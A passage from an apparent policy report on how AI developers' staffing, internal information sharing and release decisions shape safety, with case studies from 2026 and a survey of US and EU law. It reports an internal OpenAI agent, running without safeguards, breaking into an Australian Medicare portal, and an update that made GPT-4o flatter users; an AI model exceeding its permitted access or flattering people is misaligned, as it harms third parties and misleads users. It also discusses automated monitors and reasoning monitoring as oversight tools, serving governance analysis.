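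A calculation shows why the size of the informed group matters. Suppose a safety plan contains a flaw that each qualified reader has a 10% chance of spotting, and each person who knows about the project has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a year. These numbers are illustrative, and the calculation treats each person as independent.

| People who know | Chance that someone spots the flaw | Chance of a leak within a year |
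|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 0.5% |
| 40 | 99% | 4% |
| 500 | Nearly 100% | 39% |
| 5,000 | Nearly 100% | 99% |

Expanding the group from five people to 40 makes it much safer for a small increase in risk, but expanding it further to 5,000 adds almost no safety and mainly increases the risk of leaks. Real colleagues share assumptions, so the chance of finding the flaw would rise more slowly than this, which is a reason to include people from other groups and from outside the company among the 40.

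The calculation treats the project as one secret, but a developer can share different kinds of information with different groups.

| Information | Who should have it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| What the strongest internal model can do, and who is using it | All research and safety staff, and the board | People can't test or question a model they haven't heard of |
| Incidents and near misses | The same people, within days | Someone may have seen a related sign |
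| Details of a security weakness | Those repairing it, until they finish | Others could exploit it |
| Training methods | Those who use or review them | Rivals could copy them |
| Model weights | The few people who keep the systems running | A thief could take the whole model |

One risk of this arrangement is that news of a model's valuable new ability may leak. Rivals that know something is possible can start trying to reproduce it, as several companies did within months of o1. A developer might also decide that a few abilities, such as a new way to make a weapon, are too dangerous to describe to all research staff. It can still tell them that the ability exists and that specialists are handling it, without giving the method.

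Guarding the weights also doesn't stop an executive from misusing a model they can use without its normal safeguards. For that, the company needs a record of who used the model and for what, one that the executive can't edit and that is read by someone the executive doesn't control. Outside evaluators with continuing access can help with this and may notice what employees have learned to overlook.

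### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards, retrieved public and non-public data, but OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records or personal information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister released to parliament in November, to reconstruct what happened next.

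| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI's security team had documented it | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | 54 |
| From then until OpenAI's email to Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| From the email until the prime minister's office heard | From 10 September | 9 |

The prime minister's office therefore learned of the agent's actions 92 days after they happened. More than half of that time passed before OpenAI found the incident in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". People could not have read all those runs, since even at one second each, a billion runs would occupy 158 people for a year. A developer at that scale has to rely on automated monitors to pick out the few cases that people should read. Forlini reports that OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all such traffic.

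The next 29 days are harder to excuse because OpenAI's security team already knew. OpenAI may have spent some of that time verifying the case or working through others from the same review. But the agency that ran the portal could have begun closing the hole in August if someone had told it then. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the disclosure took "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

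OpenAI sent its email to Services Australia's inbox for security tips from the public. The agency's security team found it almost 36 hours later, during a daily sweep, and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The National Office of Cyber Security, Australia's AI Safety Institute and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived. The Australian government also had the specialists it needed, but the information took time to reach them.

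The case supports the claim that large organisations lose or delay information between groups, but it is weaker evidence on whether more staff would have helped. OpenAI blamed the incidents it disclosed that September on inadequate security controls and on models that improved faster than it had predicted, not on a shortage of people. There is also no evidence that internal secrecy caused the delay. A named contact at each organisation might have saved several days with little effort, but the first 54 days would have needed better monitoring.

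### The dismissal of three safety researchers

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026) explains in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang was a program manager.

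OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct and several violations. It did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face case, and it has not published the specific findings. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and reports its statement that its work requires a high degree of trust.

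The three dispute this. Korbak said the company told him in person that it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been seeking commitments from several companies to keep models' reasoning readable enough for people to monitor. Korbak and colleagues say he did so with the knowledge of board members and senior executives and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

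Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had received that access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department did not. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. The three also deny leaking to The Information for a September article about whether people could monitor OpenAI's Astra model.

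The main disagreement is over whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says they were, while the letter says that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that the company was still writing its policies as the work went on. Both accounts could be partly right, since an employee can break a written rule that colleagues had long ignored. Outsiders can't settle the matter without seeing the policies, the dates they took effect and the evidence against each person.

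A company that shares sensitive information widely needs to act when someone mishandles it, or it will have to share less. But staff who can't tell what their colleagues did wrong may stop talking to outside evaluators, or to each other, even about things they are allowed to discuss. Korbak and colleagues say this is already happening. They are parties to the dispute and no longer work at the company, so their claim needs checking against what current staff say and do.

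If the number of cases that employees flag through OpenAI's reporting process fell sharply after 1 October, while automated monitors kept finding misbehaviour at the same rate, fear would be a plausible explanation. A board member could ask for both figures, the written rules on talking to evaluators, and the name of the person who took over Korbak's contact with METR. The board can also check whether independent evaluators have received the continuing, employee-like access that Sam Altman promised on 12 September.

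## Who decides on a release, and how staffing affects the decision

Safety staff test a model and report to senior managers, who usually decide whether to release it by weighing the danger against the reasons to launch. At most large developers, a board can intervene. Staffing affects how much the managers know when they decide and whether anyone is in a position to object.

### The steps of a decision

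Companies use different names for the steps and sometimes run two together, but a complete decision has seven:

1. Reviewers write up their findings on the model's dangerous abilities and its safeguards.
2. A senior group recommends whether to release the model.
3. Someone who did not write the recommendation challenges it.
4. An executive approves or rejects the release.
5. The company sets conditions, such as who gets access.
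6. Staff monitor how people use the model.
7. The company withdraws or restricts the model if something goes wrong.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went through most of these steps in public. *OpenAI Pauses Some Work on New AI Model Over Cybersecurity Concerns* (Li, 2026) reported on 7 August that tests over the previous few days had shown large gains in coding and hacking. OpenAI said it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities", referring to the "Critical" level in its safety policy. According to *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (The Straits Times, 2026), the company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and delayed the wider release.

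By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level. During testing, Astra had found two previously unknown software flaws and combined them into one attack. Under the release conditions that Fried (2026) describes in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, only a small group of testers would get the strongest hacking abilities, and monitors could stop a suspicious task. OpenAI warned that the monitors would sometimes stop legitimate work too.

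OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the public warning. It runs the model on its own computers, so it can still tighten the conditions or switch the model off.

### Who can approve, delay or overrule

OpenAI describes its process in more detail than most developers do. Staff write one report on a model's abilities and another on its safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both, judges how much risk remains and makes a recommendation. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

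OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can delay a launch, as Peters reported in The Verge in September 2024. Its chair at the time was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, and the other members were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. Since OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the committee has belonged to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company. The company's leaders brief the committee on safety tests, but a few part-time directors without staff of their own will find it hard to notice what a briefing leaves out.

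Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for dangerous models, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether a model was safe enough. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and has since also published Risk Reports, which cover all its deployed models together. The current version of the policy is 3.4, in force since 8 July (Anthropic, 2026).

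Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect and remove a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's filing. The trust could therefore change who runs the company, but replacing directors is a slow way to stop an imminent launch. In April 2026 Anthropic also gave the trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, writes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

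Employees can also pressure a board into reversing a decision. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The dispute showed that a board's formal power is weak if most of the staff reject its decision, although it was not about a particular release.

Other developers publish less about who decides. The table combines their 2025 frameworks, some since revised, with what is known about who controls each company.

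| Developer | Who advises | Who approves | Who can delay or overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership | Safety and Security Committee |
| Anthropic | Staff who assess the risks | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, under the 2024 policy | The board, most of which the trust elects |
| Google DeepMind | Evaluation and safety teams | Google's governance bodies, such as DeepMind's AGI Safety Council | Google's senior management |
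| Meta | Evaluation teams | Senior executives | Mark Zuckerberg, who controls most shareholder votes |
| xAI | People assigned to particular risks | Unclear | Elon Musk, who controls its parent, SpaceX |
| DeepSeek | Not public | Not public | Liang Wenfeng, the founder, who controls the company |

Chinese regulators can delay a chatbot offered to the public, but outsiders don't know who inside DeepSeek can delay one. At a developer as small as Arcee, the executives who paid for the training run probably also decide whether to release the model.

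### Decisions about internal use

A developer's staff often use a model weeks before customers do. By the time a committee meets to discuss the launch, the model may already be writing code and running experiments across the company. If the model is dangerous because of what it does on its own, the decision about internal use matters more than the decision to launch.

The Hugging Face breach happened during internal testing, when OpenAI had turned off the safeguards it uses for customers. Fried reports that the company believes those safeguards would have prevented the breach. OpenAI later paused some training, including work on Astra and future versions. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, lists more secure research environments and wider monitoring of models' reasoning among the remedies.

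Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a separate review before the company uses a model internally. Such reviews depend heavily on judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the company's threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

An outside assessment, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), later reached a different view about a newer group of models. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after the date it was assessing, which was too late to affect the decision about those models, though it could improve the next one.

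Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company will try a 14-day wait. Fourteen days contain ten working days, so 12 reviewers could complete only two thirds of the hypothetical 180-person-day review. A 60-day wait would give them time to finish the review and fix any problems it found.

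### Whether reviewers are independent

In July 2026, OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice-president as its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). The Financial Times then reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and split the work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) quotes an OpenAI statement that the company's leads for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

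Reviewers who work closely with researchers can get a fault fixed during training, as the K2 Team's evaluators did. But if the same executive is responsible for the launch date and the safety review, a reviewer who wants two more weeks has to ask their own boss to miss a deadline. A developer can keep the teams together and still reduce this problem if the lead reviewer reports directly to a board committee and cannot be dismissed without its consent.

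### Whether anyone has time to disagree

Reviewers need time to finish their tests, and the people receiving the report need time to read it. At three minutes a page, a 200-page safety report takes ten hours to read. An adviser who gets it the afternoon before a meeting will have to rely on the summary, which the people recommending the release probably wrote.

In 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between rounds of model tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work. It had finished one round three days late because staff were improving their methods, and some tests still lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The longer interval gave reviewers more time, but it also meant that a model could change for longer between tests.

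Besides time, staff need managers who take a warning seriously even when it can't be expressed as a score. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users excessively. By the company's account, some expert testers had said beforehand that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because its formal tests and trials with users looked good, then began withdrawing it within days. A few more testers might have repeated the warning without changing the decision. A rule to delay a launch until someone investigates any unexplained concern would have helped more.

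### When one person holds several roles

In October 2024 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, also became its Responsible Scaling Officer, taking over the role from the chief technology officer. Senior scientists understand the models, so they may judge a strange result better than a compliance manager would. But this arrangement means the same person helps direct the research and decide whether the resulting models are safe.

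An older version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let staff anonymously report possible breaches of the rules to the Responsible Scaling Officer. A researcher might hesitate to send such a report if the officer also led the science. In 2026 the company expanded the reporting channels and let employees ask informally whether something might break the policy.

Roles also overlap at the top. Daniela Amodei is both Anthropic's president and the chair of its board. A small company of 30 people can't easily employ a risk officer with no other duties. It can instead ask an outside specialist or a director without a management job to approve the release, provided that person can see the test results and has a contractual right to delay the launch.

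### Supporting a model after release

A model needs people to monitor it for as long as it is in use. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty around the clock takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or about five after allowing for holidays and illness. Keeping both an engineer and a misuse specialist on duty takes about ten people. That is a third of the staff at a company of 30, but 0.2% at a company of 5,000.

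A large staff can still miss a basic fault. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contract workers over 11 months, or about 400,000 a day, while its bioweapons filters were off. Few people could have noticed this by reading conversations, but one engineer could have set up an automatic daily check that sent a prohibited test question and raised an alarm if the question wasn't blocked.

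A developer with too few people can limit how many customers it accepts, pay another company to host and monitor the model, or switch it off at night. None of these measures works once the developer has published the model's weights.

### Four releases compared

The release of GPT-4o in May 2024 shows how a launch date set in advance can limit the time staff have for safety testing. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's staff had about a week for the final tests of catastrophic risks, and that the company had planned its launch party before knowing the results. Outside red-teamers had started testing the model well before that week. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for staff. The model did not turn out to pose a catastrophic risk, but that doesn't show that the reviewers could have stopped the release if it had.

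In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because the model was much better at hacking than its predecessors. These organisations used it to find and repair flaws in their own software. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Restricting access for about two months gave defenders a head start and Anthropic's staff time to work on the safeguards.

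The K2 Team had fewer options with K2-Horizon, its largest open model, because it published the weights. Its review had found the model easy to misuse as an agent, so the team advised having a person approve consequential actions. But anyone with the weights can ignore that advice or train the model further to remove its refusals. If someone later finds a serious danger, the team can publish a warning or a better version, but it can't delete the copies people have already downloaded.

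| Release | What the developer knew | Who decided | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Results of a short final review | OpenAI's leaders | About a week for the final tests |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | A leap in hacking ability | Anthropic's leaders | About two months until a similar model was public |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Hacking ability at the Critical level | OpenAI's leaders | 27 days from warning to release |
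| K2-Horizon, 2026 | Easy to misuse as an agent, with several dangers untested | The K2 Team | Length of the decision unknown, and nobody can reverse it |

Open weights also help a small developer because universities and security researchers can study the model without asking permission, and together they may find more faults than the developer's own staff could. However, they find these faults after release. A developer can get some of the benefit earlier by first offering the model as a monitored service for a few weeks, or by giving the weights to a few qualified outsiders. If users or outsiders find a serious problem, the developer can still decide not to publish the weights.

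### Competition, money and leadership

A release can be rushed even when there are enough reviewers. Twice as many reviewers could have run more tests on GPT-4o in a week, but OpenAI's leaders would still have set the launch date. With K2-Horizon, however, more staff could have tested for the dangers that the review left out, and the results might have changed the decision to publish.

Competition can change the safety standard for releasing a model. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI said it might loosen its safety requirements if another company released a high-risk system without similar protection. OpenAI's leaders could then accept a risk they would previously have rejected, even if the company's reviewers did the same work.

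Developers with more money can delay a release for longer. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's cash at $131 billion in October 2026, and the company's shares rose by about 7% after it announced a delay on 30 November. A company like Arcee, which put close to half its funds into one set of models, may release a model with doubtful test results because it can't pay for another month of work.

Leaders can also change course without changing headcount. Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's October filing that the company would not slow down by itself. A month later, Amodei postponed training of the next model by at least six weeks and said the delay could be longer if security and alignment had not improved enough by January. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

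Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and Amodei decided to move more than 100 others there from the teams that build its models. One hundred people would be 6% to 11% of the research staff, based on the earlier estimate of 900 to 1,650. They could work 3,000 person-days in six weeks, though they would spend some of that time learning their new jobs.

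Leaders chose to delay the release and assigned people to work on the problems in the meantime. This case suggests that a delay is more useful when staff are free to do that work, and that hiring reviewers achieves less if they aren't given enough time.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. These developers must all publish a basic transparency report when they release a new model. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year must also publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they review risks before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. These larger developers must regularly send summaries of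 the risks from internal use to the state.

SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers, but mainly those whose job includes assessing or managing safety incidents. At a small developer where nobody formally has that job, it may be unclear whether the law protects anyone.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. None of the three state laws requires a regulator to approve a model before release.

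The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the European Commission can also designate models trained with less computation. Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, even if they publish the weights. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, restrict or recall a model, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall order can stop a company from distributing open weights, but copies already on other people's computers will remain there.

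The Act's main duties concern models that a company puts on the European market, so it is less clear whether they cover models used only internally. The voluntary Code of Practice partly addresses this. It calls on developers to assign responsibility for overseeing, managing and checking serious risks, and suggests that whoever monitors those risks should not also run research or products. Making a chief science officer responsible for the safety policy would be hard to reconcile with that suggestion.

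Companies are starting to write their procedures around these rules. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework to explain how its practices match California's law and the EU Code. Nolan reports that Amodei wants lawmakers to require risk assessments for internal training runs, as well as independent testing and auditing.

### How the thresholds treat a small developer

None of these thresholds depends on staff numbers. The following table applies the EU and California rules to four imaginary developers, assuming each has trained only one large model.

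| Developer | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 staff, $60 million revenue, 8 × 10²⁴ calculations | Basic duties, unless the Commission designates the model | None of the duties above |
| 40 staff, $60 million revenue, 2 × 10²⁶ calculations | Systemic-risk duties | Transparency and incident reports, but no published framework |
| 40-person lab in a group with $30 billion revenue, 2 × 10²⁶ calculations | Systemic-risk duties | All duties, because affiliates' revenue counts |
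| 6,000 staff, $30 billion revenue, 2 × 10²⁶ calculations | Systemic-risk duties | All duties |

A developer that stays below the legal thresholds for training computation may still have a powerful model. DeepSeek's R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 on some tests, and Epoch AI estimates that training it took 40% of the computation in the EU threshold and 4% of that in California's. A small developer can save computing power by training on a stronger model's answers, which these thresholds don't account for. The European Commission can designate a model below its threshold as posing systemic risk, but it first has to learn what the model can do.

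California's rule also uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a start-up that earned $400 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 would not count as large until 2028. By then it might have released several models and greatly expanded its staff.

Lawmakers have a reason to exempt small companies from some safety requirements. If maintaining a safety framework takes two full-time employees, that is 5% of a staff of 40 but 0.03% of a staff of 6,000. However, a developer's lack of resources doesn't make a dangerous model safer. A regulator could reduce the paperwork for small companies while still requiring tests for the most serious dangers, perhaps with public evaluators doing some of the testing.

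### A checklist for a board member or regulator

The answers to these questions should come with names, dates and documents from the last release.

- Who made the final decision, and what other jobs does that person have?
- Who could have delayed the release, and has anyone ever used that power?
- What did the strongest objection say, and who answered it?
- How long did the decision-makers have the full report before they met?
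- When did employees first use the model, and who approved that?
- Does the lead reviewer report to someone responsible for the launch date?
- Who is on duty tonight if the model causes harm, and can they switch it off alone?
- If the developer plans to publish the weights, which dangers has it not tested for?
- Which legal thresholds does the model or company fall below, and what would the developer do differently if it were above them?
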